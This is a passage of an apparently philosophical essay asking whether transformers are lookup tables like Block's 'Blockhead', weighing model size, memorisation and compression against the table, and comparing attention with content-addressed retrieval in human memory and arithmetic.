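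Klein archived the paper as a draft in August 2025, not entirely happy with it but standing by the general argument. Its weakest step is the inference from substring invariance to a lack of structure. Klein concedes that a later position could hold a complete tree of everything up to that point, but sees no obvious way for a transformer to build one. Yet the position of "rod" can collect information from "fish" and represent "fish" as a verb, without changing the earlier vector. The transformer trained on Othello does something similar when it computes the two-dimensional board from a list of moves. This shows that reading from left to right doesn't prevent a transformer from using structures richer than a list, though it doesn't show that language models build grammatical trees.

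The step about automata is also weaker than it looks. An automaton with enough states could reproduce Block's imagined catalogue of a person's behaviour, but that wouldn't show that the person merely modelled a body of text. Similarly, a transformer may compute the states of an automaton that produces human-like text, but those states could represent little more than positions in a stock phrase, or they could include the plan to end a line with "rabbit". Klein is right that the automaton need not resemble a human speaker, but we can only find out how far it does by experimenting on the models.

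## Size and compression: a model's parameters against a table's entries

Blockhead needs a separate branch for every possible conversation. We can work out with simple arithmetic whether a transformer has room for such a table.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two. The number of possible texts exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, once they are 18 tokens long. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁸⁰ texts of 80 tokens, the length of a short paragraph.

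Block's own machine would also be far too large to build. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. McDermott restricts the judge mainly to the 10,000 most common words and still finds more than 10³⁶⁷ things the judge might type in a single turn. He estimates that the whole tree has about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes.

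A transformer with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. A table of that size would have less than one bit for each possible three-token text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ of them. Even if each token had only ten sensible continuations, a table storing one bit per text would run out of space after 13 tokens.

So no transformer has an entry for each conversation, and its answers can't all be independent of one another. A machine needs a quadrillion bits to set a yes-or-no answer separately for each of a quadrillion texts. A transformer accepts far more texts than it has bits, so most of its answers must depend on numbers it also uses for other answers. The transformer as a whole therefore lacks two of the four marks of a table. But it might still store a great many texts and answer the rest by approximate retrieval, so we need to know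 how much it stores.

### How many bits a parameter can memorise

If a model reproduces a sentence from its training text, it may have memorised the sentence, or the sentence may have been easy to predict. A model that correctly answers a question about 2¹⁰⁰ may have read the answer or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by measuring how far a model helps to shorten a text:

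memorised bits = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with both models

The reference model represents general knowledge of that kind of text. Suppose we can encode a sentence in 100 bits using the reference model alone, and in 30 bits using both models. The trained model has then memorised 70 bits about that sentence. If both models predict the sentence equally well, the trained model has memorised nothing about it.

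To find the most that a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 in total. As they added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings' worth. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 memorised bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits don't serve as memory.

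The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 in its small transformers, although there too the total grew in proportion to model size. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, using invented facts instead of random strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this link between size and stored facts to estimate how many parameters a model has when its developer won't say. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

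Even the highest of these figures leaves little room for the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could memorise about 29 billion bits, which is one bit for every 520 tokens. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the model could have memorised less than a thousandth of what it read. (This assumes that the figure holds for large models, whereas the random-string tests stopped at 20 million parameters.)

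Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from the web. When there were few passages, the models memorised them. Once the passages contained more information than a model could hold, it memorised less about each one and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between them. If they are right, a transformer's small size relative to its training text is part of the reason it learns general patterns.

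### Whole pages from novels

A thousandth of the training text is still a very large amount. A novel of 75,000 words contains about 375,000 bits of information, which would take up about 100,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters could store nearly ten million such novels if it memorised nothing else.

Commercial models have memorised long passages from books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) compares text extracted from such models with the originals. In a passage of almost 150 words from J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, about a teacher and his Navajo blanket, the model made two small changes. It wrote "Spencer" instead of "Spencer'd", and it wrote that old people can get a big "kick", rather than a big "bang", out of buying a blanket.

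Nobody could predict 150 words of Salinger from a general knowledge of English, so the model must have stored the passage in some form. Given the words so far, it returns the words that came next in the book, much as Blockhead does. Most training text probably isn't stored this way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large sets of passages without duplicates, the models could complete passages from the training set hardly more often than passages outside it. Famous novels are different because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web.

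The two changes suggest how the model stores the passage. It mistakenly replaced an unusual phrase with the usual one, whereas a damaged tape would be as likely to turn "bang" into "bank" as into "kick". The model seems to rebuild the passage by combining the usual patterns of English with some stored information about where Salinger departs from them, and in this case it produced the usual pattern instead of Salinger's wording.

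### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Any model that predicts text can compress it by storing only the departures from its predictions. The better the model predicts, the shorter the compressed text.

Take a language with two symbols, A and B, and a model that always gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4. A method called arithmetic coding turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. It gives the lowest three-quarters of the range to texts that start with A and the top quarter to texts that start with B, then divides each part again in the same proportions for the next symbol:

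| Text so far | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AB | 0.5625 to 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| ABA | 0.5625 to 0.7031 | 0.1406 |

Someone who has the same model and knows that the text has three symbols can recover ABA from any number in the last range. One such number is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, so the three digits 101 are enough. The width of the range is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and a narrower range takes more digits to pinpoint. A symbol with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so an A takes 0.42 bits and a B takes 2. Ten As in a row take about 4 bits, compared with 10 if we write one binary digit for each symbol.

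If three-quarters of the symbols really are As, the average code length is 0.81 bits per symbol. It would be a full bit under a model that gave A and B equal chances. Developers train language models to minimise this quantity, −log p, for the token that comes next. Training a model to predict its training text is therefore the same as training it to compress that text.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on text, to compress pictures and recorded speech. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats designed for images and audio, reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. A store of English sentences would not help predict the next sound in a recording, so Chinchilla must have picked up regularities in each file as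 it processed it. This is closer to how induction heads work than to looking up a training example.

Chinchilla is impractical as a compressor because the recipient needs a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save on a one-gigabyte file. Compressing a new file with a model's help also differs from treating the parameters as a compressed copy of the training text. The new file can be recovered exactly because its code records every departure from the model's predictions, whereas the parameters alone lose a great deal of the training text.

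### Is ChatGPT a blurry JPEG?

The writer Ted Chiang's 2023 *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* compares ChatGPT to this second kind of compression. The JPEG format shrinks image files by discarding detail and approximating what is missing. Chiang begins with a photocopier that printed the same floor area for three rooms of different sizes because it saved memory by storing similar-looking parts of the page only once. The copy was legible, so nobody could tell from it that the numbers were wrong. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT keeps a compressed version of the web in a similar way, and that it is filling gaps when it invents facts. He adds that we may mistake its rewording for understanding, since exact quotation would impress us less.

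The comparison explains some errors well. A model with one bit of memory for every 520 tokens has to lose most details, and it tends to replace them with plausible ones. For example, DeepSeek's model credited *The Pianoplayers* to the wrong novelist when its phrase tables were compressed.

The blur is uneven, however. The passage from Salinger is almost perfectly sharp, whereas an obscure blog post may have left nothing recoverable. A more serious objection is that opening a JPEG can only return an approximation of the saved picture, while Millière and Buckner argue that language models can blend the patterns in their training text flexibly enough to produce something genuinely new. Nobody had written down the algorithm for minimum spanning trees that a model produced in November 2026, so it can't be a blurred version of a page on the web.

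Chiang also points out that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the principles of arithmetic and write the code for a calculator. He thought that the language models of the time had not done this, because they made mistakes with large numbers. But his example implies that a model could be a compressed copy of its training text and still calculate. The transformer that added modulo 113 eventually replaced its memorised sums with a compact procedure.

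### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that Blockhead's size undermines Block's argument. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that an unintelligent table could pass the test in principle, but argues that a pass is overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't a table. Suppose a machine counts as capable of conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A machine without this ability has at most about one chance in 500 of replying sensibly in 75 out of 100 conversations chosen at random. For 750 out of 1,000, the chance is about one in 10²⁷. So a machine that does this well almost certainly has the ability, and a table would need an astronomical number of entries to have it.

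Shieber estimates how long a conversation a table could cover by assuming that people speak 200 words a minute, with five bits per word. The table must then grow about 100,000-fold for every extra second of conversation. Even with a bit stored in every Planck volume, the smallest region of space that he thinks could hold one, a table filling the whole universe would cover less than a minute. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he accounts for the need to fetch replies in time when no signal can travel faster than light. This lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

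Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, uses addition to make a stronger claim. Someone who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A gives the total for every possible list. It has 10²⁰⁰ entries, so even in a universe with 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying, much like the instructions of the clerk with the 200-row table. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, and that no book small enough to exist could produce the totals in any other way. He thinks the same must be true of a book for conversing in Chinese, because conversation is far more complex than addition.

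Language models are a hard case for this argument. The heuristics in Llama3-8B fit into a few thousand neurons and usually give the right sum, but they aren't an exact method for numbers of any length. Levesque allows that a bizarre procedure can still count as addition if it extends to any list of numbers. He doesn't consider a procedure that is small, mostly right and limited in range. If such procedures exist for addition, they may also exist for conversation.

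McDermott uses the table's size to challenge the common assumption that a modest program with enough tricks could replace the table and be just as stupid. Suppose the judge gives a name and asks for it again later. The full table needs a separate branch for each possible name, but a program can store the name and insert it when the judge asks, which merges all those branches into one. This barely reduces the table's 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. To shrink it enough, the programmers would have to solve hard problems about grammar, knowledge and topics of conversation. That would be serious research in artificial intelligence, and nobody has shown that the resulting program would be stupid. A transformer merges branches in the way McDermott describes when its attention heads copy a name or a passphrase from the prompt.

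Block answers all such objections by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable exception refutes a claim about what intelligence is. In 1981 he speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that physics limits the information in a region of space whatever the matter there is made of. In 2010, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under the name NedBlock, granted that the machine is impossible and repeated that the point is conceptual.

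Someone could instead redefine intelligence as replying sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The philosopher Pruss (2024) suggests something similar on his blog, limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a person's. Block welcomes the first kind of change because it places a condition on the machine's internal processing and so concedes psychologism.

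Block is right about the definition, but Shieber's question is more useful for language models, which exist and have a known size. Their size rules out a complete table of conversations, and we can establish this without looking inside them. It doesn't show that they think, because a program that answers everything with "I love the Yankees!", like the fanatical baseball fan in Levesque's example, is even smaller and doesn't think.

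### Is a compressed table still a table?

A critic could accept all the arithmetic and still call a transformer a compressed table. Whether this supports the critic's case depends on the kind of compression.

A zip program shrinks a file by replacing repeated stretches with short references to earlier ones. If Block's programmers zipped their tape, it would still be a table. Unpacking it would restore every reply exactly, and they could rewrite one reply and zip the tape again without affecting the others. Zipping would not add replies to conversations they had left out.

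We can also compress the multiplication table into a rule: to multiply a by b, add up b copies of a. The rule produces all 144 cells, but it doesn't store the 56 for 7 × 8. To make only that cell wrong, we would have to add an exception to the rule. The rule also gives an answer for 13 × 12, which isn't in the table.

The zipped tape uses separate bits for each reply that the rest of the tape doesn't make predictable, whereas every part of the rule contributes to every answer. This is why the rule extends to new cases and the zipped tape doesn't. Levesque makes much the same distinction. He finds that the size of the table inside a procedure doesn't matter, since a person could add just as well with a table for pairs of two-digit numbers. For him, the important difference is that Book B needs only about one more page to handle lists of any length, while Book A can't be extended at all.

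Many cases fall between a lookup table and a general rule. For example, the one-layer transformer that favoured "keep in bay" as well as "keep in mind" did not store its entries independently, as a table does, but it had not learned a rule of English either.

McDermott's calculations help explain why a table is so big. A machine needs only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes, to track which of the tree's 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes it is at. Most of the machine is the part that determines the next reply from the current node. That part would have to be about as large as the tree if the replies were unrelated to one another, but a small machine could pass through the same nodes and give the same replies if they followed from common principles.

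Aunt Bertha's replies have something in common because they all come from her. Suppose the programmers filled the tape by running an accurate computer model of her mind on every possible conversation. The shortest description of the tape would be no longer than that model plus a brief instruction to run it on each conversation. Anyone who compressed the tape as far as possible might end up with something like the model, and could get a reply from it without unpacking the tape. The model wouldn't be finding its replies on a list, though philosophers could still argue about whether it thinks.

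A transformer contains both kinds of compression. Its memorised passages resemble zipped entries, and Merullo and colleagues could remove most of them without harming the model's logical reasoning. Each new page of Salinger would take more bits to store, while an induction head stays the same size however many pairs of tokens it has to continue.

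## Human memory is also addressed by content

Critics who say that language models merely retrieve things by similarity often imply that people do something better. But people also retrieve things by similarity, which suggests an argument in the models' defence:

1. Human thinking relies on retrieving memories that resemble, or partly match, a cue.
2. People are not lookup tables.
3. So a system can rely on this kind of retrieval without being a lookup table.
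4. So relying on it doesn't make a transformer a lookup table.

We can call this the parity argument, because it applies the same standard to people and machines. It rebuts the claim that retrieving by similarity is enough to disqualify a system from thinking. It doesn't show that transformers think, since search engines also retrieve by similarity, and few people believe that search engines think. It also doesn't apply to Blockhead, which needs an exact match and does nothing except retrieve.

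The second premise is easy to defend. *Key-value memory in the brain* reports estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10⁷ to 10¹⁵ bits. McDermott's version of Block's tree has 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, far more than even the highest estimate, so nobody has such a tree stored in their brain. The first premise needs evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

### Recalling a whole event from one part

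In pattern completion, the brain restores a whole pattern of activity from part of it. *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3* gives the example of a friend asking whether you have been to a certain restaurant. You may remember meeting someone there, and then another guest's dog or the piano. Research on pattern completion concentrates on the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. In a part of the hippocampus called CA3, many neurons connect to one another, much as the units do in a Hopfield network.

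*The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* describes an experiment in which rats learned, in a single trial, to associate two flavours of food with two places. Later, the taste of one flavour was their cue to go to the right place. A drug that blocked NMDA receptors, which help neurons change the strength of their connections, impaired learning if the rats received it beforehand, but it didn't stop them from recalling a place they had already learned. A drug that blocked ordinary signals between neurons impaired both learning and recall. So the rats needed to change connections to store the memory, but not to retrieve it. A transformer likewise retrieves facts without changing its parameters.

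*Assigning Function to Adult-Born Neurons* describes another experiment, in which mice learned to swim to a hidden platform using four landmarks. When the researchers removed three landmarks, normal mice still searched in the right place. Mice without working NMDA receptors in CA3 searched there much less, although such mice do well with all four landmarks. They seem to have had the memory but struggled to recall it from a partial cue. But their receptors were already missing during training, so they may also have stored the memory differently.

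Researchers disagree about where pattern completion happens. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues against the view that CA3 stores memories the way a Hopfield network does. The parity argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it relies only on the observation that part of an experience can bring back the rest.

### Sparse distributed memory

In 1988, Pentti Kanerva described a way for neurons to find the stored memory that best matches a cue, such as a familiar face in poor light. In his model, sparse distributed memory, every memory has an address of ones and zeros. The distance between two addresses is the number of digits in which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are two apart.

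Each neuron also has a fixed address. To store a memory, the system adds a copy of it to every neuron within a certain distance of the memory's address, so each neuron holds the sum of many memories. To retrieve a memory, the system adds up the contents of every neuron within the same distance of the query. It then sets each digit of the result to 1 or 0 by majority vote.

A memory whose address is close to the query has copies in many of the neurons that the system reads, so it gets more votes. Suppose that addresses have ten digits, that there is a neuron at each of the 1,024 possible addresses, and that the system reads and writes within a distance of 3. If the memory contains three items, their weights might be:

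| Distance from query to item | Neurons that count for both | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.12 |

The closest item has more than half the votes, so it wins on every digit and the system returns it exactly. (Kanerva called his memory "sparse" because realistic addresses are much longer, and only a tiny fraction of them have neurons.)

The number of shared neurons roughly halves with each step down the table. Attention's softmax behaves similarly, because each equal drop in a key's score divides its weight by the same factor. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) showed that the two sets of weights nearly coincide if the queries and keys all have the same length and the softmax favours the best match to the right degree. However, attention has no majority vote, so it returns a blend of items in cases where Kanerva's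 system would return the closest one.

To test whether trained transformers meet the second condition, Bricken and Pehlevan examined translation models that rescale their queries and keys to a standard length. These models had learned how strongly to weight the best match, and the learned settings fell between the setting that lets Kanerva's memory store the most items and the setting that makes it most tolerant of inaccurate queries. Estimates for GPT-2 roughly agreed.

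Kanerva's model fits the wiring of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its granule cells could act as the neurons with addresses. They send signals to Purkinje cells, which could take the majority vote by firing only when their total input is high enough. But this region is best known for coordinating movement, and Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that the model doesn't explain some features of the cerebellum, such as how Purkinje cells store time intervals. Their result shows how neurons could carry out something like attention, but it is weak evidence that people think this way.

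### Does the brain have separate keys and values?

Hopfield's network compares a cue with the stored memories themselves, whereas a book's index helps readers find a subject but contains none of what the book says about it. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie propose that human memory is more like a book with an index. In their account, the hippocampus stores keys, which should differ from one another so that the right one is easy to find. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores values, which should accurately record what happened.

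Several findings fit this division of labour. When someone recalls an event, patterns of activity from the original experience reappear in the neocortex, and this depends on the hippocampus. When birds hide food across more than 100 sites, each cache has its own hippocampal pattern, even if several are at the same site. When people learn two routes that share a stretch of road, their hippocampal patterns for that stretch become less alike, which should help them tell the routes apart. Training a transformer can likewise change which keys a query matches.

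Experiments on fear in rats also fit this account. A day after learning to expect a shock in one setting, rats froze there but not in a different setting. After a week they froze in both. After a brief return to the original setting, they distinguished between the two again, unless they had damage to the hippocampus. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the visit supplied a precise cue, which the rats with hippocampal damage couldn't match to a key.

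Separate keys could also explain why people often know that they know something before they can recall it. They take less time to judge whether they will be able to answer a trivia question than to answer it. Making the question's wording more familiar strengthens their feeling of knowing but doesn't help them recall the answer. Perhaps the feeling comes from matching the question to a key, before they retrieve the value.

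Gershman and colleagues think people forget mainly because they fail to retrieve memories, not because the memories disappear. In one experiment, people learned a location for each word in a set. As time passed, they could recall fewer locations, but they recalled those as accurately as before. This is unlike Chiang's blurry JPEG, in which everything remains available but loses detail.

Gershman and colleagues call the links between key-value memory and the brain speculative. For example, their theory implies that the hippocampal patterns for the shared stretch of road could become similar again, but nobody has tested this.

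### A transformer with a sense of place

Suppose you see a cat, then walk one block north to a dog, one block east to a frog and one block south to a pig. If you walk one block west, you should see the cat again. You have never taken that last step before, so you can't predict the cat by remembering what followed that step. You have to work out where you will be and then recall what you saw there.

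Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, trained a modified transformer on tasks like this. An ordinary transformer's position codes record only word order, but this model learned how to update its codes with each move. Attention compared the code for the current place with the codes for earlier places and returned what the model had observed at the places that matched.

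After the transformer was trained in many simulated environments, parts of its position code resembled grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around. Parts of the attention calculation resembled the hippocampus's place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one place. Whittington and colleagues also showed that, with some simplifications, an existing model of the hippocampus retrieves memories by attention without the softmax. They stress that they have linked transformers to a model of the hippocampus, and that similar-looking cells alone would not show a close relationship with the brain.

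Their model retrieves by similarity, but it has to compute the query first. If people find their way like this, retrieval and calculation are parts of the same process, and it would be odd to say that people are only retrieving.

### How people remember 6 × 7

*Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* reports broad agreement that people store most simple multiplication facts in memory and retrieve them from a network of associations. When they make a mistake, they usually give the answer to a related problem, such as 28 (7 × 4) for 8 × 4. According to *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, people are more likely to answer 6 × 8 with 42 (6 × 7) or 54 (6 × 9) than with 47 or 49.

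Someone who added up sixes and lost count could also arrive at 42 or 54, so these mistakes don't prove that people retrieve the answers. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people only have to say whether a given answer is right. *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* describes one in which people took longer to reject a wrong answer if it was a multiple of one of the numbers in the problem. Seeing the problem seems to bring related answers to mind even when people don't have to come up with one.

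People's memories of multiplication facts are therefore less independent than the cells of a printed table. Their mistakes also resemble those of Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, which often output the answer to a different question about the same subject.

### How practice replaces calculation

Children first add by counting, and most psychologists think they later remember the sums. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains this change by assuming that every time we attend to a problem, we store a separate memory of it and retrieve any earlier ones. A beginner has no memories of the problem and must calculate. After some practice, the person calculates and searches memory at the same time, and gives whichever answer comes first. As memories accumulate, the fastest one arrives sooner, until the person can stop calculating.

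Logan's theory predicts the usual pattern of improvement with practice:

time = a + bN^(−c)

N is the number of attempts, a is the shortest time the person could reach, b is how much longer the first attempt takes, and c sets how quickly the person improves. If a is 0.5 seconds, b is 2 seconds and c is 0.5, the first attempt takes 2.5 seconds, the fourth 1.5 and the hundredth 0.7. Many theories predict such a curve, but Logan's also implies that practice on some problems helps little with others, because people store answers to particular problems.

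*Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* describes one test of this, in which people repeat sums with the same letters, such as A + 2 = C, many times and then switch to new letters. *Ability to Consolidate Instances* reports a similar pencil-and-paper test with 137 children, who got faster over 20 repetitions along the predicted curve. New items slowed them a great deal, but not quite to their original speed, so they had probably learned something general as well.

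Logan describes automatic performance as "single-step direct-access retrieval of past solutions from memory". This has all four marks of a table, since the person retrieves each problem's own stored answers in one step. If Logan is right, practised adults do simple sums with something like a lookup table, and their method may be more table-like than Llama3-8B's rules of thumb. But nobody concludes that these adults are lookup tables, since they can still count when they need to and use remembered sums to find new ones. For example, someone might add 5 and 7 by remembering that 5 + 5 is 10 and then adding 2.

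### Counting that feels like remembering

Even for sums as easy as 2 + 3, some psychologists doubt that adults remember the answer. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, timed 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Their main analysis covered the 51 who said that they remembered the answers to nearly all the small sums. For each increase of 1 in the total, these people's answers slowed down by:

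| Type of sum | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Two different numbers, both 4 or less | 46 milliseconds |
| A number added to itself | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 added to a number above 4 | 7 milliseconds |
| Other sums with totals of 7 to 10 and a number above 4 | no clear effect |

Retrieving 3 + 4 shouldn't take much longer than retrieving 1 + 2, but counting to 7 takes longer than counting to 3. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore think that adults find the smallest sums by counting so fast that they don't notice it. To add 3 and 2, an adult would move three steps along the number sequence and then two more. People can attend to only about four things at once, which might explain why the method stops working for numbers above 4. The results for slightly larger sums are consistent with retrieval.

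Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, point out that people added 1 and 4 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 and 3, although both sums require counting to 5. They also show that a model in which people retrieve answers, and related sums interfere with one another, predicts the times for the smallest sums. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, object that this model also predicts that people will slow down on the other small sums, which they didn't, and the dispute remains open.

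The parity argument holds either way, because even if people count, they have to retrieve the next number from memory at each step. A small sum would then be a chain of lookups, like the clerk's long addition.

But the dispute does show that people can be wrong about how they think. If Uittenhove and colleagues are right, people who count believe they are remembering, much as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had used another method. We should be cautious about self-reports like those in *Give or Take*, where people said they had retrieved the answers to 63% of additions and counted for 24%.

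### Does a similar formula mean a similar mechanism?

Much of the resemblance between transformers and human memory is mathematical, and a critic could say it proves very little. Almost any neural network layer can be described as a key-value memory, even one that only rotates vectors. Researchers have also matched attention to both the cerebellum and the hippocampus, which differ greatly in structure and function, so the match is weak evidence about how either works.

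This is a good reason not to base the first premise on formulas. But behaviour also supports the premise. For example, someone may remember a piano when a friend mentions a restaurant, or answer 8 × 4 with 28. These observations show that people retrieve by similarity, regardless of how transformers work.

The critic could reply that people and transformers retrieve in different ways, so retrieval by content might disqualify a transformer even though it doesn't disqualify people. That is possible, but the critic has to say which difference matters and why. As Block's Martians illustrate, a difference from human psychology isn't enough to disqualify a system.

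### Memory that keeps learning

Human memory also changes throughout life and is tied to perception and action. The rats learned in a single trial where to find food, and they could walk there. A language model normally learns nothing lasting from a conversation.

These differences may matter to whether transformers think, but they don't make a transformer a lookup table. A robot could choose each movement by looking up everything its sensors had detected so far in Block's imagined catalogue of a person's behaviour. It would perceive and act while still working as a lookup table, and it would seem to learn because its past would be part of every key.

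Conversation also doesn't seem to require the ability to form new memories of events. Whittington and colleagues cite evidence that people with severe impairments of the hippocampus can talk and understand language well. These people can still learn in other ways, so they are less fixed than a trained transformer, but they show that someone can lose much of their ability to remember new events and still think.

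### Is retrieval all that a transformer does?

A critic could accept that people retrieve by similarity but add that they also check, combine and reason about what they retrieve. If a transformer only retrieves, the parity argument compares a whole machine with one part of a person. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar comparison, likening the transformer to the hippocampus because both connect separate items and retrieve context from partial cues. It treats each as one component of a larger system and calls the analogy functional, not anatomical.

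The parity argument isn't enough to answer this objection, because it shows only that retrieval doesn't count against a transformer. Whether transformers do more than retrieve has to be tested on transformers themselves, and the experiments on Othello and addition suggest that some do. The comparison with the hippocampus also leaves out language, which language models are best at, since people can still use language when their hippocampus is badly impaired. Whittington and colleagues suggest, however, that areas of the neocortex involved in language may also work like transformers.

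Someone who adds 5 and 7 by way of 5 + 5 is reasoning with remembered sums, which also counts against the objection's assumption that we can separate reasoning from retrieval in people.
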